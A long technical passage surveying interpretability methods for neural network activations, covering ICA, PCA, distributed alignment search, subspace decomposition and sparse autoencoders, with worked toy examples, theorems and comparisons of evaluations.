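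A component can have a good label without isolating a feature. Suppose a feature is active, with value 1, on 1 per cent of tokens and accounts for only 10 per cent of a component's variance. The rest is roughly Gaussian interference from other features, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Among a million tokens, about 1,600 with the feature would score above 1.3 on the component, compared with about 7 without it. Anyone who read the top examples would label the component confidently, although most of its variance came from other features. Its excess kurtosis would be only about 1, whereas most of the components that the experts examined had values above 10, so those components were probably cleaner than this one or responded to rarer features.

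### Comparing ICA with larger dictionaries

Liu and Han also compared ICA with publicly released sparse autoencoders on two standard tests. The first measures whether a few features are enough to recognise a topic. To recognise world news, for example, a linear classifier is trained on only the k features whose average values differ most between world news and other news. ICA was competitive with the autoencoders in all three models and consistently better than PCA.

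The second test measures whether zeroing the N features most associated with a topic disrupts a classifier for that topic more than classifiers for other topics. ICA did better than the autoencoders when N was small or moderate, but the autoencoders matched and sometimes outperformed it when N was large.

ICA's smaller number of features helps explain this. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the comparison included a Gemma autoencoder with about 16,000 dictionary entries. For both tests, Liu and Han treated the positive and negative halves of every ICA component as separate features. This is how a ReLU on each half-axis can separate up to 2m features, and it gives Gemma at most 4,608. Removing 100 features takes away more than 2 per cent of the ICA basis but only about 0.6 per cent of the dictionary. Disrupting other topics is therefore harder to avoid with ICA as N grows.

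Size does not fully explain the results, since smaller autoencoders did worse than ICA on the topic-recognition test in the one Gemma layer where Liu and Han tried them. The two methods also find partly different directions. Most ICA components had a moderate match to their nearest autoencoder entry, but the cosine was 0.75 for one component in GPT-2 and only 0.10 for another. ICA's success shows that m well-chosen directions capture much of the information useful for these tests. However, the tests cover a few broad topics, so a method could do well on them while missing thousands of rarer features.

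### Rebuilding activations from 64 numbers

Another test of a basis is how well a few coordinates per input can rebuild the activations. If the features are sparse and each has its own axis, a few coordinates should be enough, though which ones will differ between inputs.

Delisle and Tan set aside the dominant first principal axis and compared three ways of rebuilding the rest. The first used the next 64 principal axes for every token. The second used whichever 64 principal axes had the largest coordinates for each token. The third was a sparse autoencoder that could use 64 dictionary entries per token, with four times as many entries in the dictionary as there were dimensions. The table gives the share of the remaining variance that each method left unexplained.

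| Model | Same 64 axes for every token | Best 64 axes for each token | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

For Gemma 2 2B, the first axis holds about 78 per cent of the variance, so the figures of 0.43 and 0.21 correspond to roughly 10 and 5 per cent of the total variance.

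The autoencoder's advantage is large, but its dictionary for Gemma has 9,216 entries, while PCA has only 2,304 axes. Identifying one entry in a list four times as long takes two more bits, or 128 more bits for all 64. Results for smaller dictionaries suggest that size explains only part of the gap. In separate runs on GPT-2, halving the dictionary to 1,536 entries raised the unexplained share from 0.149 to 0.176, still far below PCA's 0.36. But even that dictionary had twice as many entries as the layer has dimensions.

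PCA is also not the best rotation for this task, because its axes are optimal only if every token must use the same 64, and here the 64 can differ from token to token. Suppose that the features for French and cooking are rare, have equal variance and never occur together. With the feature axes, one coordinate is enough to rebuild any input. PCA returns the diagonals instead, because the two features are slightly negatively correlated, and one coordinate along a diagonal misses about half of the input's squared length. A rotation trained to make the coordinates sparse might narrow the gap in the table considerably. Without that comparison, the figures show that an autoencoder beats the principal axes, but not that it beats every rotation.

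### Learning a rotation from a proposed variable

PCA and ICA ignore what later layers do with the activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from a hypothesis about the computation and looks for a rotation that fits it.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it first computes the sum s of the first two. The researcher runs it on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, and on a source input, 4 + 5 + 6, so s is 3 in the base run and 9 in the source run. If some part of the activation vector holds s, copying that part from the source run into the base run should change the answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

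DAS learns which part to copy. It rotates the activations and copies the first k of the new coordinates. With the corresponding k axes as the columns of a matrix P, the altered activation vector is

h′ = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base).

Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the network gives the answers the hypothesis predicts. The researcher then tries new pairs of inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the network gives the predicted answer.

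Learning a full rotation takes a lot of computation, so *RAVEL* (2024) trains only the k axes whose coordinates will be copied. In the original method, the researcher must choose k. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns k by gradually sharpening a soft boundary between the coordinates to copy and the rest.

DAS finds a subspace, but not a particular set of axes within it. If we rotate the k axes within the subspace by O, then P becomes PO, but the copied vector stays the same because (PO)(PO)ᵀ = POOᵀPᵀ = PPᵀ. A successful swap can therefore show where s is, but it gives no reason to prefer one coordinate system for the values of s over another.

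### When a swap misleads

A swap can produce the predicted answer even if the network does not normally use the copied subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen. Take a layer with two coordinates. The first differs between the source and base inputs, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the output, but is zero on both inputs:

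h_source = (1, 0) and h_base = (−1, 0).

Copying the whole vector from the source to the base has no effect on the output, because the second coordinate stays at zero. Now copy only the part along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The two vectors differ by √2 along v, so the result is

h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. The swap used a difference that the network ignores to activate a dormant pathway. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that v carries the variable.

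Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where a language model completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". DAS found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Feed-forward layers are especially prone to the problem because they usually have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many combinations of neurons have no effect on what the layer adds to the stream. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream that did carry the positions, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They regard the residual stream as a safer place for such swaps.

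In a reply, Wu and colleagues dispute the claim that DAS had activated a dormant pathway. Showing that later layers ignore part of the direction is not enough to establish that claim. If both coordinates in the example carry the variable, with h_source = (1, 1) and h_base = (−1, −1), later layers still ignore the first coordinate, but copying along v gives (1, 1), exactly the vector that the source input produces. Whether the pathway is dormant depends on whether the part of the direction that affects the output also varies on ordinary inputs.

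The effect of copying one part of the activation vector can be checked against the effect of copying the whole vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that if a swap changes the activations only slightly, the effects of its perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect on the output. In Makelov and colleagues' example, copying along v raises the second coordinate by 1 and copying along the other diagonal lowers it by 1, so copying both leaves it at zero.

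Such excesses are common in published results. On CausalGym, a set of tests for these methods, the typical score for DAS is two to three times the score for copying the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect on the output. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of switching the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

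They also found that ordinary DAS had effects at places in the residual stream where copying the whole vector had no significant effect, so working in the residual stream is not a complete safeguard. A learned rotation is better evidence when, on inputs not used to choose it, its effect is about as large as the network's own.

### Finding subspaces without a proposed variable

DAS can find only the variables that a researcher proposes. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduces a method that divides a whole layer into subspaces using only the layer's activations.

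They start from the premise that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word cannot be both "the" and "under". As in the toy models with correlated features, mutually exclusive features can share dimensions, while features that occur together, such as the previous word and the topic, tend to become perpendicular.

Huang and Hahn tested this on a toy model with 40 features in 12 dimensions, divided into two groups of 20. At most one feature in each group was active on any input, and the groups were independent. After training, feature directions overlapped within each group, but the two groups occupied perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces. A rotation could therefore put the two groups in separate coordinates.

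Finding that rotation without knowing the features is the purpose of neighbor distance minimization. Imagine three features in the horizontal plane and two on the vertical axis, with at most one of each kind active. Seen from above, all the activations lie on three lines, so each point has close neighbours. A wrong division might group one horizontal direction with the vertical axis. The activations would then spread over the whole of that plane, with larger gaps between them. The method therefore looks for a rotation that makes nearest neighbours as close as possible within each subspace. If ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the nth rotated activation vector in subspace s, and N is the number of vectors, the quantity to minimise is

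(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ min over n′ ≠ n of dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₙ′⁽ˢ⁾).

The method can also be justified without relying on groups of alternatives. Small distances between neighbours roughly mean low entropy. A rotation leaves the entropy of the whole activation vector unchanged, so lowering the entropies of the subspaces makes them less dependent on one another. The method starts with many small subspaces. During training, it measures the mutual information between them (how much one reveals about another) and merges any two that remain too dependent. In the toy model, it found two six-dimensional subspaces, and each responded almost entirely to one group.

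Huang and Hahn tested GPT-2 Small on five pieces of information whose role in the model was known from earlier research, such as the previous word or the starting year in a sentence about a span of years. They changed one piece at a time in the input, swapped each subspace in turn and measured the effect on the output. If one subspace held the information, nearly all the effect should come from swapping it. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect.

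| Method | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| PCA, better of two orderings | 0.38 |
| Subspaces built from groups of autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.71 |

The clearest result was for the previous word, where one subspace had an effect of 3.60 and the next largest was 0.03. The effect for the subject's name was less concentrated, with a coefficient of 0.50 before any adjustment for the subspaces' sizes. Huang and Hahn chose the settings for their method on these same five tests, so 0.71 is probably somewhat too high. They gave the autoencoder features the same advantage, but random rotations have no settings to choose.

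In one layer, the method divided GPT-2's 768 dimensions into 11 subspaces. Five mostly held the last few words, and others held the previous word, the position in the text, the topic and whether a word had occurred before. Huang and Hahn could not interpret the remaining two.

They also tested larger models on texts that contradict what a model has learned, such as one stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When asked which prize he won, Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated the error about 60 per cent of the time. If his name is replaced with an invented one throughout the text, the model's stored knowledge no longer supports the answer "Physics". Copying a single 256-dimensional subspace from such runs into runs on the original text made the model repeat the error every time. If only the first mention is replaced, the text no longer supports the answer "Literature". Copying the same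 subspace from those runs had no effect. The subspace therefore seems to matter for the model's stored knowledge but not for information in the text.

The method partly protects against misleading swaps, because it does not choose subspaces for their effect on the output. In the example above, the coordinates along the two diagonals are equal on both inputs, so each determines the other. The method would avoid that division or merge the two directions. However, it assumes that the important subspaces are perpendicular, and a rotation cannot separate them if they are not. Its smallest subspaces in GPT-2 have 32 dimensions, so it also cannot isolate a variable that occupies only one or two.

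### Values on a circle

Some variables need several dimensions even when no other variable uses those dimensions. Huang and Hahn cite work by Engels and colleagues on subspaces for days of the week, months and years. The days of the week form a cycle, and a layer can represent them as seven points on a circle, each 51.4 degrees from the next. Moving two days ahead is then a turn of 102.9 degrees, whether from Monday to Wednesday or from Saturday to Monday.

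As with the pentagon, a later layer can use a bias and a ReLU to pick out a single day, but the plane has only two axes, so no rotation can give each of the seven days its own.

This plane also has no natural axes. If all seven days are equally common, the variance is the same along every axis in the plane, so PCA again can't single out a pair. Kurtosis is also the same along every axis. If a day appears on a fraction p of tokens and the activations in the plane are otherwise zero, it is 1.5/p. At 1 per cent that is 150, high enough for a search based on kurtosis to find the plane, but not to pick out particular axes within it. Turning the axes can't make the two coordinates independent either, since their squares add up to 1 whenever a day appears.

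One could count the days of the week as seven features, one for each day, or as two, the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle. Engels and colleagues treat such a set of points as one feature with several dimensions. Huang and Hahn suggest that each of their groups of alternatives is a feature of this kind. On that view, a rotation can separate variables but leave their values mixed. For example, one of GPT-2's 11 subspaces has 96 dimensions and mostly holds the current token. A rotation can separate this subspace from the one for position, but it cannot give each of the model's 50,257 tokens its own axis.

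## Overcomplete dictionaries in place of a basis

Giving each of GPT-2's tokens its own direction requires more directions than any basis contains. An overcomplete dictionary is a list of n directions, where n is greater than the layer's width m, with a rule for choosing the few that combine to form each activation vector. If the directions are the columns of a matrix D, the aim is to find h ≈ Dz for each activation vector h, where z has one value per direction and most of the values are zero.

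A basis gives every vector exactly one set of coordinates, so it needs no such rule. If an overcomplete dictionary spans the layer, there are infinitely many ways to write each vector, for the same reason that different feature values can produce the same activations. In the pentagon, feature 1 with value 1 produces the vector (1, 0). Features 2 and 5 with value 1.618 each produce the same vector, and so does feature 1 with value 2 and the other four with value 1, because the five directions add up to zero. These descriptions use one, two and five directions, so choosing the first requires a preference for fewer active directions.

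### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding turns this preference into an optimisation problem. For each activation vector, it looks for the values z that minimise

‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large values, which pushes most of them to zero. To learn the dictionary as well, the usual algorithms alternate between solving for the values with D fixed and improving D with the values fixed. The columns of D must have a fixed length, since otherwise doubling a column and halving its value would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Instead of using a penalty, one can allow at most k nonzero values. Finding the best such z is NP-hard in general, so practical methods approximate it. Orthogonal matching pursuit, for example, adds the column that best matches the remaining error, refits the values of all the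 chosen columns and repeats.

Solving a new problem for every activation vector is slow when there are hundreds of millions of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a formula that it learns. Its encoder computes

z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b) + bₑ),

and its decoder computes the reconstruction ĥ = Dz + b. The vector b removes the typical activation before encoding and restores it afterwards. Each row of Wₑ takes a weighted sum for one entry, and a negative bias in bₑ keeps that entry at zero unless the sum is large enough. Gradient descent adjusts all of these weights together to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σzᵢ.

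The penalty makes the values too small. Suppose a single entry of length 1 can rebuild a vector exactly with value t. Minimising (t − z)² + λz gives z = t − λ/2 instead. Many newer SAEs therefore limit the number of active entries directly. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more entries than others. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

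### What a one-step encoder misses

An SAE's encoder computes one set of weighted sums, then applies one simple nonlinear step. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that such an encoder cannot exactly recover all sparse feature values when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once, even where a better algorithm could.

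The reason is close to the rank argument against linear readouts. Suppose that features i and j are active with positive values. The ReLU or top-k step must then pass on the weighted sum for feature i unchanged. If aᵢ is the list of weights for that feature and cᵢ its constant term, exact recovery requires

aᵢ·(fᵢwᵢ + fⱼwⱼ) + cᵢ = fᵢ

for all positive fᵢ and fⱼ. This forces aᵢ·wᵢ = 1 and aᵢ·wⱼ = 0. If every pair of features can occur together, the encoder's weights multiplied by W must therefore give the d by d identity matrix, which is impossible when d exceeds m. The nonlinear step can silence absent features, but it can't correct the value of a present one. If only one feature is ever active, the condition aᵢ·wⱼ = 0 disappears, and one step can be enough.

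In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) generated activations from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and trained pairs of SAEs from different random seeds. They matched the entries of each pair and divided the number active in both SAEs by the number active in either. This overlap was 0.49 for a version of the top-k SAE that allows negative values. It rose to 0.91 when they kept the same dictionaries but computed the values with orthogonal matching pursuit, so the directions were mostly right and most of the disagreement came from the encoder. An SAE whose encoder refined its estimate in five rounds reached 0.997.

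The results were different for Pythia-160M, a small language model. The five-round encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between seeds fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A better solver can also reconstruct activations well but recover the features poorly. In a synthetic benchmark described by Shi and colleagues, matching pursuit does this by exploiting overlaps between the true directions to improve the fit. O'Neill and colleagues nevertheless found that more powerful encoders gave more interpretable features on GPT-2.

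### When activations determine the directions

Recovering feature values from known directions and finding unknown directions are different problems, and solving one need not solve the other. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while using different entries. Conversely, it can be possible to find every direction from the activations even though no linear map recovers the values.

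Feature directions can be identified at best up to order, scale and sign. Renumbering the features leaves the activations unchanged, and so does doubling a direction while halving its feature's values. Reversing both a direction and the sign of its feature's values also leaves the activations unchanged, but this is ruled out if the values must be nonnegative.

ICA provides a classical example. Eriksson and Koivunen's condition for separating sources with a linear map, described earlier, rules out more sources than sensors. But if the sources are independent, none of them is Gaussian and no two directions lie on the same line, the distribution of the mixtures still determines every direction up to these ambiguities. The triangle shows how this is possible. Cumulants are statistics that add up when independent quantities are added: the second is the variance, and the fourth equals the excess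 kurtosis if the variance is 1. For three independent features with equal cumulants κ₄ and κ₆, the fourth and sixth cumulants along an axis u are

κ₄ Σ(wᵢ·u)⁴ and κ₆ Σ(wᵢ·u)⁶.

The fourth cumulant is 1.125κ₄ along every axis, so kurtosis can't distinguish the features' directions from any others. But the sixth is 1.031κ₆ along each feature's direction and 0.844κ₆ at 30 degrees to it. With enough data, one could use this difference to find all three directions, although the layer's two activations still can't give three independent values.

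Feature directions are easier to recover when the features are sparse. If four features have directions in three dimensions, no three of them in one plane, and exactly two features are active on each input, then the activations lie on six planes, one for each pair of features. Each feature's direction is a line where three of these planes meet, while any other line where planes cross belongs to only two, so finding the planes is enough to find the directions. This method needs inputs with many different combinations of features, because two features that always occur together define a plane but not the two lines within it. It also needs more dimensions than there are features active at once. In the pentagon, any two directions span the whole layer, so the pairs can't be told apart by the planes they span.

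### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that activations determine the feature directions without assuming a known number of features or a probability model for their values. Their result allows one more ambiguity, since another valid dictionary may split a feature into several entries. They assume that each input has a small, bounded number of active features, that active values are not too small on average, and that the directions are nearly perpendicular. Their most demanding condition is that when one feature is active, the chance that any particular other feature is active must be well below 1/√d, where d is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features, for which the limit is 1/16, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it. For a million features the limit is one in a thousand, and the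 topics "Paris" and "France" surely exceed it in ordinary text.

They also prove that one training method finds the directions. The method sets the biases so that each entry is active on a chosen share of inputs. The proof assumes random directions, a sufficiently wide SAE, and an SAE output scaled down so far that the entries learn independently.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares dictionaries of different sizes. Suppose that a dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly from at most k entries, that all combinations of k entries occur with sufficiently varied values, and that the dictionary allows stable recovery of those values. Then any smaller dictionary of the same kind that also rebuilds every activation exactly must use at least 2k entries on some input. Any exact dictionary, whatever its size, needs at least k entries on some input,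 and any with the same size and the same k is the original in a different order. This is a strong form of uniqueness, but it assumes that all combinations occur, which is not true of real features.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two training runs learn nearly the same dictionary and values if the reconstruction error is small, the dictionary nearly preserves lengths for the combinations of entries that occur, and those combinations are varied enough. The theorem does not require a true list of features. Its bound on the difference between runs shrinks to zero along with the error. On Pythia-160M, however, their SAEs left errors of 0.15 to 0.18 on activations scaled to length 1, so it is unclear how much the theorem guarantees for them.

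*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that an SAE can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one is active at a time, and the dictionary contains (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. If the encoder uses the same three directions and a ReLU, the SAE rebuilds (1, 0) from the first two entries and (0, 1) from the first and third, each with value 0.71. The reconstruction is perfect, although no entry points along a feature. A penalty on the sum of the values would favor the true directions, which need a sum of 1 instead of 1.41. The theorem therefore applies most directly to SAEs trained on reconstruction alone with a loose limit on the number of active entries.

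Training can also get stuck. In another example by Tang and colleagues, one entry responds to both features and outputs their average, (½, ½), while the other is always zero. A perfect solution exists, but changing only the encoder or only the decoder gives no improvement. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is why resetting inactive entries during training helps, and they propose fixing some entries to known directions.

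Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, find that an SAE with the best reconstruction fully recovers the feature values only when features are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, the triangle's features have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. No decoder can distinguish the original values from 0.4, 0.2 and 0, but the SAE does not return those sparser values even though its directions are correct. All these recovery results assume that sparse features generated the activations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies the best dictionaries for data that need not satisfy this assumption.

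Experiments with known features confirm that how well an SAE reconstructs activations is a poor guide to whether it has recovered the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of dictionary entries. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions to within a cosine similarity of 0.8. A top-k SAE found 99.9 per cent of them, so recovery was possible. When some features were thousands of times more common than others, the top-k SAE found 43 per cent and the other three designs found 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

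### Composed features and the data's own axes

A dispute about a toy model is about what counts as recovering its features. The model has a two-dimensional layer with four features. Features x₁ and x₂ lie on opposite halves of the horizontal axis, and y₁ and y₂ lie on opposite halves of the vertical axis. Every input has one x feature and one y feature, as a coloured shape has one colour and one shape. SAEs trained on this layer mostly learned diagonal directions, which correspond to combinations such as x₁ with y₁.

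The experimenters regarded this as a failure because the SAEs had not found the known features. Critics replied that an SAE is trained only on the activations, not on the experimenters' list of features, and that the diagonals were the data's own axes. We can check this reply by calculating the average sum of the SAE's values for each choice of directions. In this calculation, all directions have length 1, and feature values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

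| Inputs | Sum with original directions | Sum with diagonals | What the SAEs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One x and one y feature, with equal values | 1 | 0.71 | Mostly diagonals |
| One x and one y feature, with independent values | 1 | 0.94 | Almost always diagonals |
| One feature alone in 75% of inputs, otherwise as in the second row | 0.63 | 0.77 | Original directions more often, but not reliably |

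The critics were right about the first case. Every activation vector lies on a diagonal. Four features along the diagonals, active one at a time, would produce exactly the same data, so no one could tell from the activations which features the experimenters had chosen.

Their reply is weaker in the second case. The activations fill a square evenly, so their variance is the same in every direction and the diagonals are not principal axes, contrary to one critic's claim. The horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent, but the coordinates along the diagonals are not. ICA would therefore recover the original axes, along which the excess kurtosis is −1.2, compared with −0.6 along the diagonals. The SAE learns the diagonals because its penalty is 6 per cent lower there. The diagonals are "the data's own axes" only if the axes are chosen to make the coordinates small rather than independent.

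In the third case, the penalty is lower for the original directions, so an SAE that misses them has failed to minimise it. The penalties for the two choices are equal when about 22 per cent of inputs contain a single feature. Above that share, features occur alone often enough to make the penalty lower for the original directions.

### Different seeds, split entries and absorbed features

No list of true features exists for trained language models, but researchers can check whether repeated training gives the same dictionary. Nelson and colleagues trained top-k SAEs with 4,096 entries, 40 of them active at a time, on Pythia-160M. Matched entries from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.81. The Jaccard overlap between active entries was 0.40, so about 23 of the 40 entries active on a typical input had an active counterpart in the other SAE. Letting entries take negative values raised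 the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of 40. SAEs with only positive values often learn separate entries for opposite directions, which makes matching harder.

Other measurements look more reassuring. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and others compared two GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 entries each and found that 94 per cent of the entries in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also cite Gerasimov and others, who found that the entries that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The entries that don't recur mostly respond to rare surface forms, but together they occupy subspaces that do recur. The circle of weekdays is similar, since the data determine its plane but no particular axes within it. A description of such a subspace may therefore hold across training runs, even though a label for one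 of its unstable entries applies only to a single run.

Larger dictionaries often replace one entry with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A split can reveal real distinctions, but the training objective can also favor splits that don't match any. In a test described by Shi and colleagues, Makelov and others generated points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the data had only two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries still had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary with two. Makelov and others also found that at least ten entries in a dictionary for GPT-2 shared the information about which of two names came first. These entries were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious meaning.

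Absorption makes an entry inactive on some inputs that contain its feature. Suppose one feature means "starts with S" and another means "is the word *short*", with perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ of length 1. The second never occurs without the first, so the activations for "short" are w₁ + w₂. As in the earlier example of French recipes, the penalty is lower if a single entry, here the second, points along w₁ + w₂ and reconstructs the vector by itself. The first entry can then be inactive on "short", for example if its encoder weights are w₁ − w₂. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the "starts with S" entry is now inactive on a word that starts with S. Absorption can happen without more features than dimensions, so it is not evidence for or against superposition.

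Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and others found a case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B. An entry for words beginning with S generally worked well but was inactive on "short", where an entry specific to that word was active instead. Setting the specific entry to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the wrong ones, by more than 6, while doing the same to any other entry had an effect of less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35 per cent. These rates depend on thresholds that the researchers chose, and the tests covered only first letters. Dictionaries that are too small have the opposite problem of merging correlated features into one entry.

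### What dictionaries leave unexplained

Even very large dictionaries do not rebuild activations completely. Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million entries, each explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in a middle layer. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and others fitted the unexplained share to the formula

0.186 + 2.708/n^0.317,

where n is the number of entries. This gives 25 per cent for 131,072 entries and 22 per cent for a million. If the formula held for ever, no dictionary of this type could reduce the unexplained share below 18.6 per cent. That limit is an extrapolation and does not apply to other methods.

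Some of a sparse dictionary's reconstruction error has structure. In experiments by Engels and others, a linear function of the original activations predicted parts of this error, with an average R² per coordinate between 0.15 and 0.72. This may be because activations contain a dense component, active on most inputs, that the dictionary cannot represent with only a few features, or because training missed rare features.

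The variance an SAE leaves unexplained does not measure how much of the model's behaviour it misses. Shi and colleagues describe a layer in which the direction with the highest variance had almost no effect on the output after the first position in a text. An ordinary SAE used 593 dictionary entries for this direction, whereas an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. A direction with little variance can also have a large effect, so an SAE with a small reconstruction error may still omit something that matters to the model's output.

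### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual evaluations can detect when an SAE has learned very little about directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder's random initial directions fixed. The second let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above. The third fixed the encoder's random weights and trained only the thresholds and the decoder.

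The best restricted versions scored close to the fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 when a language model had to predict from a short description whether an entry would be active, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single entry. On a test of editing facts, such as changing the country associated with Paris without changing its language, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues argue that some of a dictionary's tens of thousands of entries will match a concept by chance.

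A cosine of 0.8, or an angle of 37 degrees, still leaves room for learning. If r is the random starting direction and g is a feature direction perpendicular to it, the vector 0.8r + 0.6g satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The restricted entries could therefore have learned a good deal about the features, so the versions with completely fixed parts are a stricter test. The SAE with a fixed decoder explained 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for a fully trained one, and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing. But both scored 0.70 at recognising concepts from single entries, so a good score on that test is little evidence that the directions are right.

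Other tests can distinguish trained directions from random ones. Shi and colleagues report that a fixed random decoder did much worse than a trained one at controlling GPT-2's choice between two names through edits to a few entries. In a model trained on chess games, dictionaries reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a randomly initialised model. Linear probes, trained separately for each property of the board, reached 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as criticism of the evaluations, not as a verdict against SAEs.

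### Features that persist in larger dictionaries

Peng and colleagues argue that we should expect much of the variation between dictionaries if models have a definite set of features. Under their assumptions, a dictionary too small for all the features recovers the most common ones, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. They compare this to choosing a limited vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for the combination, but would then need an awkward description for a tree alone. Separate words are worth having if trees and pavements sometimes occur apart, as single features did in the third case of the toy dispute.

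They tested this on two models that turn texts into embedding vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of the features matched. Principal components mostly did not match at all, and the share that did never exceeded 15 per cent. Independently chosen random directions would not match, so these results are harder to dismiss than high interpretability scores.

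The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost as a dictionary grows will return as the dictionary grows further. Peng and colleagues found examples in hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, all of which the SAEs recovered best at the two largest sizes. But in the standard tests on Gemma 2 2B, absorption became worse in almost every SAE design as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries. The two results may be compatible, since the theory requires a suitable number of active entries and the return may come only at larger sizes. However, nobody has shown that this happens in the middle layers of a language model, and a feature that recurs in many dictionaries may still play no part in what the model computes.

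### Where dictionaries have been useful

When researchers already know which concept they want to find, simpler methods usually do better than SAEs. Wu and others compared ways of detecting 500 named concepts in two Gemma models, and five methods trained on small sets of labelled examples outperformed SAE entries. Kantamneni and others found that classifiers built on SAE entries did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, even when data were scarce or labels were noisy.

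Dictionaries are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. The entries from Claude 3 Sonnet included some that may represent insecure code, deception and flattery, and strengthening some of these changed the model's output in the expected way. Anthropic's researchers selected successful examples and adjusted the strength by hand, so these cases do not show how reliably an entry would detect deception in general. A researcher can use such an entry as a first guess, then collect labelled examples and train a probe for the same concept.

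## Reading algorithms from weights: where a change of basis works and where it fails

A list of features describes what a layer represents, but an algorithm also includes the steps that turn some features into others, which are in the weights. Elhage and colleagues argue that people can usually make sense of a weight only if it connects two things they already understand. An unsuitable basis therefore hides the algorithm as well as the features. This is easiest to see in small networks, because researchers can check a proposed algorithm against the whole network.

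### Addition on a circle

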